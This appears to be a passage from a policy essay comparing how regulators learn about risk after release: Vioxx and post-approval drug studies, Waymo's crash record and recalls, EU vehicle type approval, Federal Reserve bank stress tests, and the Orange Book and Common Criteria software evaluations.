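In 2004, Jüni and colleagues combined the randomised trials in the order they became available. They found that in the trials available by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). The probability of such a difference arising by chance was 1%, which would have just met the stricter threshold for ten looks. Merck disputed the analysis, and Jüni's team had the benefit of hindsight because they knew which harm to look for. Still, a regulator that had pooled the trials each year would have had strong grounds in 2000 to demand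 a trial designed to measure heart risk.

Merck ran no such trial before the withdrawal. The decisive evidence came from the colon polyp trial, which happened to include a placebo group and follow patients for up to three years. In that trial, 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo.

In 2005, Graham and colleagues published an estimate of the harm Vioxx had done. They first searched the records of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, and found that the odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher among people taking Vioxx than among those taking a similar drug, celecoxib. The confidence interval ran from 10% higher to more than twice as high. They then used national prescription figures, the increases in risk seen in the trials and an assumed normal rate of heart disease to estimate that there had been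 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

That range mainly reflects a choice between different trial results and is not a confidence interval. The true uncertainty is wider, because ordinary users may have differed from trial patients in their health and in how long they took the drug. Even so, two trials and the Kaiser records all pointed to a higher risk. With so many users, an increase of a few cases per thousand people a year would harm tens of thousands.

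### Required follow-up studies

The strongest way to look for harm after approval is to make the company run a new study, ideally a randomised trial. The FDA can require one to confirm an accelerated approval or an approval based on animal tests, to test a drug in children, or to investigate a safety concern. The agency has increasingly relied on evidence gathered after approval, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

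A required study can still be too weak to show whether a drug causes harm. South Korea made companies follow patients who took newly approved drugs. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 of these studies and found that none had a comparison group. In one, 40% of patients had some adverse event and 7.5% had a serious one, but without a comparison group, nobody could tell how many of those events the drug had caused.

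Many required studies also finish late or never start. Woloshin and colleagues reported in 2017 on 614 follow-up studies that drug companies owed the FDA from 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed 54% of them and had not begun 20%. Another 25% were delayed or still under way, and some of those under way may have been on time. In 2022, the health department's inspector general found 104 drug applications with accelerated approval and unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial was past its original completion date. Some delays have legitimate causes, such as a shortage of patients.

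The companies' incentives explain much of the rest. Before approval, a company must finish its trials before it can earn anything from the drug. After approval it is already selling the drug, and a follow-up study costs money and may reveal a harm that reduces sales. A good result is also worth less than it was before approval, because many doctors assume that an approved drug works. The regulator, too, is under less pressure after approval. Companies with new applications press it for decisions by fixed dates, but nobody with comparable influence is waiting for an overdue safety study.

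A regulator can make studies more likely to finish on time by setting deadlines for enrolling patients as well as for completion, since slow recruitment reveals a failing study years before its final deadline. It can also publish a list of overdue studies by company. Neither measure will do much unless missing a deadline costs the company more than finishing the study.

### Vehicles without an approval gate

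American vehicle safety regulation relies much more on evidence from use. Since the 1960s, the federal government has set safety standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Car makers certify that their own vehicles comply and can start selling them without waiting for approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and tests some models afterwards. If the maker or the agency finds a safety defect, the maker must recall the vehicles and fix them at its own expense.

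These standards contain few requirements for how well software should drive. NHTSA therefore depends heavily on reports, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* describes how a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. Drug regulators cannot expect to hear about individual injuries so reliably, because drugs have no cameras or sensors to record them.

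Researchers have to clean the reports before using them to measure safety. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. Removing cases that were not real crashes, were not on public roads or did not involve the automation left 736. The team judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 159 of these to the police. The others included very minor bumps. In 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting, which should reduce this problem.

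Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Among those 159 crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars and 41 involved driverless cars from Cruise, a rival that has since stopped operating. Waymo publishes its mileage, but Cruise did not, so nobody outside Cruise can compare the two companies' crash rates. The same gap weakens voluntary drug reports, but it would be much easier to close for driverless cars because every company knows how far its cars have driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the present system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

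### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's own calculation, they had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Teoh and colleagues independently reached almost the same figure with less data.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
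| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 81% lower |
| Human drivers' rate in San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

The agreement is reassuring, but the two teams measured different things. Waymo counted every reported injury, while Teoh's team left out crashes that a person probably would not have reported to the police. Waymo also raised the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without that adjustment, Waymo's advantage would fall to about 74%.

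The choice of streets matters even more. Waymo gave extra weight to the areas where its cars drive most, while Teoh's team used whole urban areas. This difference probably explains much of the fivefold gap between their human rates for San Francisco. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, since crowded streets have more crashes, but it relies on a statistical model that outsiders need to check.

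Injuries were lower partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. But Teoh and colleagues also found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds that people would report to the police, which empty cars cannot explain. Austin was the exception, with a rate 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes.

Neither comparison shows whether the vehicles cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Teoh's team found no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test with no deaths would need, but its main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. That combined rate is 95% lower than for human drivers.

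The results also apply only to the roads the two teams compared. Both teams excluded freeways from their figures for human drivers, and Waymo's problems in 2026 occurred mostly on freeways.

### Recalls and California's freeway ban

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving, made changes and resumed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo then stopped freeway driving and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 of its driving systems, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Because Waymo owns all its cars, by 29 June it had updated every one that could drive without a human. Recalls of ordinary cars take much longer, since many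 owners ignore the notice.

The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure south of San Francisco, and the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

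California acted before the federal regulator did. It requires driverless cars to have a state permit, an approval step that the federal government lacks. On 11 November its Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar the company from freeways, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" to people working in construction zones. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then also stopped driving on freeways in other states, but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

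On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent fix at the end of the month. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo had already finished the update for that second recall on 6 November. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) records that the company had also recalled 3,791 systems in May because they might drive onto flooded roads.

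An earlier recall raises the same doubt about whether the fixes work. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo noticed in September 2025 that one of its cars had slowed for a school bus and then driven on before the bus withdrew its stop sign. The company said it had updated all the affected cars by that November. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that, a year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, because most known incidents had happened after it.

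Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so a regulator that counted only crashes would have missed them. It makes sense to judge this fault separately from the company's overall record, because a fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still expose road workers to a risk that is easy to avoid. Regulators should therefore collect near misses as well as crashes, and check after each recall whether the incidents have stopped.

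### European type approval

The European Union requires new types of vehicle to be approved before they are sold. A car maker submits a new type to the authority of any member country, an approved testing body checks it against common rules, and the resulting approval is valid throughout the EU. The authority also checks that the factory can keep building cars to the approved design. For fully automated vehicles, EU rules from 2022 also require track and road tests, an audit of how the maker manages safety, and reports from the maker on how the vehicles perform in use.

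Type approval lets an independent examiner look for faults before a vehicle goes on sale, but the examiner can be too lenient or run the wrong test. Makers can choose which country's authority to approach, and they usually pay the testing body, so the authority and the testing body both have some reason to be lenient. Type approval also failed to catch Volkswagen's rigged diesel cars. The EU has since required its members to test more vehicles already on sale.

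Road deaths cannot show which system works better. The United States has more than twice as many per person as the EU, but Americans also drive further, often in larger vehicles, and the two regions have different roads and speed limits.

Under a European-style system, an authority could have tested Waymo's cars in construction zones before allowing them onto freeways, and again after the June update. The tests would probably have caught a car that ignored every row of cones, but Waymo's cars failed only in some closures, so the result would have depended on which layouts the examiner chose.

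## Using repeated tests to learn about risk: banks

A supervisor cannot test a bank once and approve it for good, because the bank's holdings, the economy and the behaviour of other banks all keep changing. Large American banks increased their lending by about 10% in 2025, mostly through credit cards and loans to businesses. A hotel loan that is safe in a boom may be nearly worthless in a recession. If several banks sell the same bonds at once, the price falls, and banks that still own those bonds lose money too.

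Supervisors look mainly at a bank's capital, which is what would be left for shareholders if the bank paid everything it owed. A bank with $100 billion of assets that owes $92 billion to depositors and lenders has $8 billion of capital. It can lose that much before its debts exceed its assets, though depositors would probably withdraw their money before then. Because some assets are riskier than others, supervisors divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which a typical business loan counts at full value, a safe mortgage at half and an American government bond at zero. The capital ratio they watch most closely, called common equity tier 1, includes only the capital that absorbs losses most reliably.

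In a bank stress test, a supervisor estimates how far this ratio would fall in a severe but plausible scenario, usually a deep recession.

### How the American test works

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, the American central bank, supervises the country's largest banks. It has run stress tests every year since 2011, though it generally tests the smaller banks in the group only every second year. The 2026 test covered 32 banks.

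The Fed starts by writing a nine-quarter scenario. The table shows the main figures the Federal Reserve (2026) published for its two latest scenarios.

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% (up 5.9 points) | 10% (up 5.5 points) |
| Fall in economic output | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
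| Interest rate on ten-year government bonds | Falls to 1.0% | Falls to 2.3% |

Unemployment in the test's scenario always peaks at 10% or higher, so it rises more when actual unemployment is low. Without this rule, the test could be easiest at the height of a boom, when borrowers look safer than they are. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes the rule as a way to counter that effect. Michael Barr is a Fed governor who was at the Treasury during the first American test in 2009.

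Each bank then sends the Fed detailed data on its finances, and the Fed runs the data through its own models. One model might estimate how many credit card customers stop paying when unemployment reaches 10%. In the 2026 test, the Fed projected that banks would lose 17.1% of their credit card balances but only 1.5% of their ordinary American mortgages. Projected losses on all loans ranged from 0.7% at Charles Schwab, which is mainly a stockbroker, to 20.7% at Synchrony, which issues store credit cards.

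Banks also earn money during a recession, so the Fed projects their income as well as their losses. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) projects total losses of $708 billion, including $625 billion on loans. The banks earn $719 billion before losses and, after setting money aside for the losses, make a combined pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion. Because the losses arrive sooner than the income, the combined capital ratio still falls from 12.8% to 11.2% in the fourth quarter, a loss of roughly $200 billion of capital, before recovering to 12.7% by the end.

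The Fed records each bank's lowest ratio because the bank would be most likely to fail at that point. All 32 banks stayed above the legal minimum of 4.5%. First Citizens came closest to it, at 6.7%. The ratio of Deutsche Bank's American arm fell the most, by 8.2 percentage points, but it started at 22.6%.

*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the combined fall of 1.6 points was the smallest since the Fed reformed the test in 2020. Projected loan losses were higher than in 2025, but a rise in projected interest income more than offset them, so the small fall does not show that the banks' loans had become safer. The Fed's models partly base a bank's income under stress on its recent income, so a good year makes the bank look stronger in an imagined recession. That is reasonable if the income comes from loyal customers who will keep paying, but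 much less so if the bank earned it by lending to riskier borrowers at higher rates. The comparison with 2025 is also inexact because the Fed tested ten more banks in 2026.

### From a test result to a capital requirement

The Fed normally turns the result into a stress capital buffer, an amount of capital that each bank must hold on top of the minimum:

buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + one year of planned dividends

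If the result is below 2.5%, the bank still has to hold 2.5%. The Fed adds the dividends because it projects the lowest ratio as if the bank had stopped paying them to ordinary shareholders.

In the 2026 test, for example, Capital One's capital ratio fell from 14.3% to 11.0%, a drop of 3.3 points. If it planned to pay dividends equal to 0.3% of its risk-weighted assets over a year, its buffer would be 3.6%. With the 4.5% minimum, it would need a ratio of 8.1%. American Express's ratio fell by only 0.8 points. With dividends of, say, 0.6%, its buffer would be 1.4%, but the floor would raise it to 2.5%, making its total requirement 7%. The largest banks must also hold a surcharge because their failure would do more damage.

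A bank that uses part of its buffer can stay open, but it faces automatic limits on dividends, share repurchases and bonuses. If Capital One's ratio fell to 7.5%, it would have used 0.6 of its 3.6 points and could pay out at most 60% of its recent profits. The limit tightens in steps and reaches zero when less than a quarter of the buffer remains, which for Capital One means a ratio below 5.4%. The bank therefore has to keep a larger share of its profits as its capital falls, even if no official orders it to.

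The example is hypothetical because the Fed did not use the 2026 results to set buffers. It was changing its models, and in February it voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027. Barr (2026) dissented, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that those buffers were already outdated. They came from the 2025 test, which started from the banks' accounts at the end of 2024.

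### The 2009 test

By early 2009, investors could not tell which large American banks were solvent. The banks held complicated investments tied to mortgages, and many could not credibly estimate how much they might lose. Investors assumed the losses would be very large and drove down bank share prices, which made it harder for the banks to raise the capital they needed.

The Treasury and the Fed responded by testing 19 of the largest institutions against a deeper recession than forecasters expected. They concluded that ten needed another $75 billion in total. In May they published the result for each bank and gave the ten that fell short six months to raise the money. Nine raised it from private sources, and GMAC, a car finance company, took government money. According to Barr, the cost of insuring against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis.

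In her case study of bank stress tests, written for Microsoft, Kathryn Judge explains why investors believed the results. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that fell short and could not raise money from investors. Supervisors usually hesitate to publish bad news about a bank because it can start a panic. In 2009 they could risk a demanding test because they had the means to deal with whatever it revealed.

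The government was also guaranteeing bank debt and lending on a huge scale at the time, so nobody can say how much of the recovery the test produced. But European supervisors ran similar tests without enough money behind them, and what happened there supports Judge's explanation.

### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

In July 2010, European supervisors published test results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. In November, Ireland had to ask the European Union and the International Monetary Fund for a rescue, largely because of its banks. A much tougher Irish test the following March found that four banks, including those two, needed €24 billion.

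The newly created European Banking Authority ran the next test in July 2011. Eight of the 90 banks failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed easily, with a projected capital ratio of about 10% against a pass mark of 5%. Three months later it could no longer borrow enough to operate, and the governments involved broke it up. Bankia, a large Spanish lender, also passed, but Spain had to take it over in May 2012.

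These scenarios omitted the danger that worried investors most, that a European government would fail to repay its debts. In 2010 the supervisors applied losses only to the government bonds that banks held for trading, although banks planned to keep most of their bonds until they matured. The 2011 scenario still did not include a Greek default. The tests also missed Dexia's other weakness, its dependence on short-term borrowing, because they measured capital.

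The supervisors had reasons to choose a mild scenario. Europe had no common fund that could put capital directly into a failing bank, so a government that exposed a large shortfall might have had to fill it alone, and some could not afford to. A regulator planning any public test should therefore decide who will pay to fix the problems it finds before deciding how severe to make it.

The 2011 test had one useful by-product. The authority published each bank's government bond holdings by country, so investors who distrusted the official scenario could apply their own.

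### What investors learned

Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, studied how bank shares moved around the release of the 2009 American results. Investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares did worse at banks with larger shortfalls than expected. Petrella and Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as Information Producers*, found that the 2011 European results also gave investors useful information. Investors can evidently learn something from a test even when its pass mark is too low, provided the supervisor publishes the details.

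Later American tests still moved prices. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, found bigger price changes and more trading than usual when the Fed published results, particularly for riskier banks. However, a price movement shows only that investors learned something about the result. Some may have been reacting to the dividends a bank could now pay, and the result may have been a poor guide to how the bank would fare in a real crisis.

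The results may have become too easy to predict. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), Glasserman and Tangirala looked at banks that took part in both the 2013 and 2014 tests and found that their projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. If the same banks lose the most in the same way every year, the test adds little new information, and banks can adapt their holdings to it.

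Banks have the opposite complaint, that their requirements change too much from year to year. Both can be true, because the correlation is high if the banks that lose most in one year also lose most in the next, and it can stay high when every bank's losses rise by a quarter. A bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets needs another $5 billion of capital if its buffer rises by one percentage point, even if its position relative to other banks has not changed.

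### Effects on lending

A bank can meet a higher capital requirement by raising capital or by making fewer risky loans. *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks reduced their lending, especially to relatively risky borrowers. This is partly what supervisors want, since a bank that lends more cautiously is less likely to need rescuing.

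Small firms felt the effects of the tests because they are riskier than large ones and have fewer places to borrow. In *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (2020), Cortés and colleagues found that the banks most affected by the tests lent less to small businesses and charged them higher interest rates. These banks raised rates mainly where they had branches near the borrowers, and cut lending most where they had none. Total lending to small businesses did not fall, however, because smaller banks took over much of it.

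That result makes the tests look less harmful to borrowers, but it also means that some of the risk moved to banks the Fed does not test. A small bank's failure does less damage than a giant's, so the financial system may still be safer, but supervisors cannot confirm this by looking only at the tested banks. An average can also hide firms that lost out. *Stress Tests, Entrepreneurship, and Innovation* (Doerr, 2021) found that tested banks cut business loans secured by the owner's home, and that fewer new businesses started in the counties that relied most on those banks.

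The tested banks were also the largest, and they faced several other new rules in the same years. The studies can only partly separate the effects of the tests from those of bank size and the other rules, for example by comparing banks for which the tests implied different amounts of extra capital.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had about $209 billion in assets when it failed on 10 March 2023. Its customers had deposited large sums while interest rates were close to zero, and the bank had invested much of the money in long-term government and mortgage bonds. The Federal Reserve then raised rates by more than four percentage points in a year. Older bonds fell in value because investors could buy new ones that paid more.

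By the end of 2022, the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid for them, and its entire capital was about $16 billion. Accounting rules allowed it to leave those losses out of its capital as long as it did not sell the bonds, so its official capital ratio was a healthy 12%. On 8 March, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds and needed to raise capital. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning it closed.

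The Fed had never put Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) through its supervisory stress test. In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for banks with less than $250 billion in assets, and the Fed then moved banks of SVB's size to a test every second year. The Fed also gave fast-growing banks time to prepare, so SVB would have faced its first test in 2024.

The bank did have to run its own tests of whether it could meet sudden withdrawals. The Fed's review of the failure, published that April, found that the bank had repeatedly failed them. Its managers also had a model that showed the danger from rising interest rates. In 2022 they changed the model's assumption about how long depositors would stay, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it.

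An earlier supervisory test would probably have missed the problem. The Fed's scenarios described recessions in which interest rates fell or stayed low, and in such a recession the bank's bonds would have gained value. The test also measured capital and did not project a rush of withdrawals. More frequent testing would not have helped unless the Fed had also changed the scenario.

The main scenario for 2026 had the same gap, since interest rates fell in it too. The Fed has run additional scenarios without linking them to capital requirements, and Barr mentions one with stagflation (rapid inflation in a stagnant economy). This is an easy way to look for risks that the main scenario omits, but a supervisor who finds a problem that way must still persuade or order the bank to fix it. The Fed generally tests some banks only every other year, including First Citizens, which bought most of Silicon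 Valley Bank after it failed.

### Secret models and published ones

For most of the test's history, the Fed described its models in general terms but kept the details from the banks. Barr compares full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. Suppose the Fed's model projects losses of 4% on a type of loan that would lose 9% in a recession. If a bank moves $20 billion into those loans from another type that the model correctly projects to lose 9%, its projected losses fall by $1 billion, while its true risk stays the same. If every bank does this, they will all hold the same type of loan, with losses the model underestimates, when the recession comes.

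Banks have already exploited the little they know about the test. Barr reports that in the late 2010s some bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They offered little protection, because the banks would have had to keep renewing them, and the price would have risen sharply as a recession approached. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

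Secrecy can also discourage useful investment. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Leitner and Williams analyse a bank that chooses its investments without knowing how the regulator will judge them. If the regulator reveals its model, the bank can invest heavily in assets whose risks the model underestimates. If the model stays secret, the bank may avoid assets that would benefit society, for fear of failing the test. The regulator can reduce this fear by making the test easier, but Leitner and Williams show that revealing part of the model may still be better, for example when banks are keen to take risks or when a shortage of capital would do little harm. Their argument is theoretical and does not measure the size of either effect.

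Another argument for disclosure is that it helps correct mistakes. In the 2026 test, the Fed projected that Morgan Stanley would lose 48.5% of its business loans, compared with 9% for all the banks together. Morgan Stanley's business loans may be that unusual, or the model may estimate their losses poorly. These loans are a small part of the bank's lending, but a similar error in a larger portfolio could tie up billions of dollars. A bank cannot effectively challenge such a figure without knowing how the model produced it.

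Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios in draft and invite comments, because the test results determine how much capital banks must hold. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, agreed with many of their criticisms. When the Fed proposed publishing the models in October 2025, she complained of limited transparency, "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), which belongs to one of the groups that sued.

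Barr voted against the proposal and warned, in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), of an "ossified exercise" that would give false comfort. If the Fed must consult the public before each important change to a model, it will adapt more slowly to new risks. The comments are also likely to be one-sided, because banks have reason to point out where a model overstates their losses but not where it understates them. A regulator that corrects only the errors it hears about will therefore steadily weaken the test. It could counter this by comparing its projections with later losses and publishing the errors in both directions.

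Barr's example of a test that ossified is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the American mortgage market. Their regulator published its model in a rule. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that, while the rule was in force, the regulator never updated the parts of the model that predicted defaults and early repayments on standard mortgages, and that its scenario for house prices was too mild. The government had to take control of both companies in September 2008. The case shows how much harm an outdated model can do, but it doesn't show that disclosure always leads to stagnation, because the regulator could have updated a published model.

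A regulator can prevent banks from temporarily selling assets to do better on a test by recording each bank's holdings before it releases the scenario. The Fed published its draft 2026 scenarios in October 2025, but tested the banks on what they owned at the end of December. A bank could therefore have sold the assets that fared worst in the scenario and bought them back in January. Lisa Cook, another Fed governor, acknowledged that early publication could let banks adjust their balance sheets, though the freeze on buffers limited the risk in 2026, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. Recording holdings first would not stop banks from adapting over several years to models that seldom change.

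### The rule of September 2026

Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 on 30 September 2026 to adopt the reforms. The Fed will invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. It will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results instead of only the latest one. The averaging begins in 2028 so that it uses only results from models the public has had a chance to comment on.

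Banks with large trading businesses will face two versions of a sudden market shock each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. This makes it harder for banks to arrange their positions around a single shock. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese report by the journalist 鲍 on the Fed's vote to change its stress tests, is the source for these details. It also gives the Fed's estimate that the changes will reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half.

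Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Suppose a bank's projected fall in capital is 3 points one year, 4 the next and 3 again in the third. Under the old method, its requirement rises by a point and then falls back. With two-year averaging, it is 3.5 points in both the second and third years. Two consecutive averages share one year's result, so the change between them is half the difference between the other two results. If results vary at random around a stable level, the typical change is therefore half as large as under the old method.

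Averaging also delays the response to a real change in risk. If a bank takes on much riskier loans and its projected fall in capital jumps from 3 points to 5, its requirement rises by only one point at first and reaches the full amount a year later. Smaller swings in the requirement help banks plan, so the delay may be worth accepting for large, stable banks. It is harder to justify for a bank growing as fast as Silicon Valley Bank did, and a regulator could drop the averaging for any bank whose assets had grown by more than a set amount.

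Bowman defended the final rule as a way to assure the public that losses and capital requirements properly reflect the risks banks take. The Fed does not expect the rule to materially change total capital in the banking system. Barr, who again cast the only vote against, expects the rule to weaken the test considerably and leave banks less able to withstand a crisis. The Fed does not plan to use models that take account of public comments until 2027, so neither forecast has been tested yet.

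One way to check changes to the Fed's models would be to compare the losses that the old and new models project for the same banks in the same scenario. If projected losses fall after each round of comments, the Fed should be able to show that actual losses were lower than its old models predicted.

### A test that both informs and binds

American supervisors have always used the test to constrain banks as well as to learn about risk. In 2009 they required ten institutions to raise capital. From 2011 the Fed could also block a bank's plans to pay its shareholders, either because the bank had too little capital or because its planning was poor. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan for poor planning, although the bank had stayed above the minimum capital ratios. The 2020 reform abolished objections based on poor planning and tied each bank's capital requirement directly to its numerical result.

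The link between test results and buffers gives banks a strong reason to take the test seriously, but it also gives them a reason to game it and to challenge it in court. Barr would end this link and set buffers by a general rule, with higher requirements for banks that trade heavily. The Fed would still test each bank and publish the results. He thinks the law would then not require the Fed to publish its models for comment, and it could change the scenarios whenever a new risk appeared. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants supervisors to use the test mainly to find weaknesses and press banks to correct them.

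Barr admits that a general rule would fit individual banks less well. Two banks with the same total risk-weighted assets could face the same requirement even if one would lose far more in a recession. Barr would let the Fed impose a special requirement in exceptional cases, but a bank could challenge that too. Managers might also take the test less seriously if failing it had no consequences for them.

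The freeze on buffers made 2026 a partial trial of this separation, because the Fed published every bank's result without changing any bank's requirement. Banks then paid out record amounts in dividends and share repurchases. This is weak evidence of how they would behave under a permanent separation, because they knew that results would affect requirements again in 2027.

A regulator could keep both functions by running two kinds of test. One would set capital requirements using a stable scenario and published models, which banks could check and dispute. The other would look for unexpected dangers using secret scenarios that changed every year and carried no automatic penalty, much as supervisors already do with simulated attacks on banks' computer systems. The same division might suit periodic reviews of AI developers. Running both tests costs more than running one, and the approach works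 only if supervisors follow up on what the secret scenarios reveal. Supervisors knew about several of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses more than a year before it failed but did not make the bank correct them in time.

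## Testing systems in use and repairing them: cybersecurity

Most software goes on sale without anyone's approval, and its makers repair it as people find flaws. Governments first tried something closer to requiring approval before release.

### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s several people could use one computer at the same time, and the American military had to stop users without security clearance from reading secret files on it. The Defense Department spent a decade funding its own secure systems, then decided to grade commercial systems. It published its grading rules in 1983, and people called them the Orange Book after their orange cover.

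The grades ran from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. For a C2 grade, an operating system had to make each user log in, let the owner of a file decide who could read it, and keep a record of what users did. From B1 upwards, the system had to enforce labels such as "secret", whatever the file's owner wanted. A1 also required a mathematical analysis of the design. Companies could still sell ungraded software, but a 1987 policy told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, so companies needed that grade to sell to those agencies.

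Few products completed Orange Book evaluation. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including some for successive versions of the same product. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. Steven Lipner reviewed a draft of the Orange Book and later worked on software security at Microsoft, so he knew the makers' side well.

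Makers and evaluators often disagreed about what the rules meant. An early draft of the rules had named an IBM security product as a likely C2, but in 1984 it received only a C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that new files would be free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought providing this guarantee would slow the system down too much. Evaluators also demanded more design documents than makers had expected, and companies hired people to write documents that their developers never used.

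Businesses did not want the labels that began at B1, although the book was written on the assumption that they would. A Navy experiment also found that labels made a military email system almost unusable. In *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, Schneier (2001) blamed the book's commercial failure on expensive testing, control by a few laboratories, and grades that did not suit civilian buyers.

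### The Common Criteria

European governments had their own scheme, so a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. In the late 1990s the two sides replaced their schemes with a shared one, the Common Criteria. The maker writes a document stating what the product protects and against which threats, then pays a licensed laboratory to check those claims. The laboratory evaluates the product at one of seven assurance levels. A higher level means the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product resists stronger attacks.

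An evaluation could take a year or two, and by then the maker had often replaced the product or was about to. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996, but it didn't receive its C2 grade until late 1999, a few months before Windows 2000 went on sale. Windows 2000 received its Common Criteria certificate in October 2002, a year after its successor, Windows XP, went on sale. A certificate also covers only one exact version with particular settings, so customers had to choose between installing a security patch, which meant no longer running the certified product, and leaving a known hole open.

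Evaluation did not make products noticeably safer. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software, and according to Lipner, evaluated products did no better under attack than others. Evaluators mainly checked that security features existed and worked as documented, but attackers could exploit a single programming mistake anywhere in millions of lines of code. In 2014 the American scheme concluded that broad evaluation of operating systems was not worth its cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of specific features.

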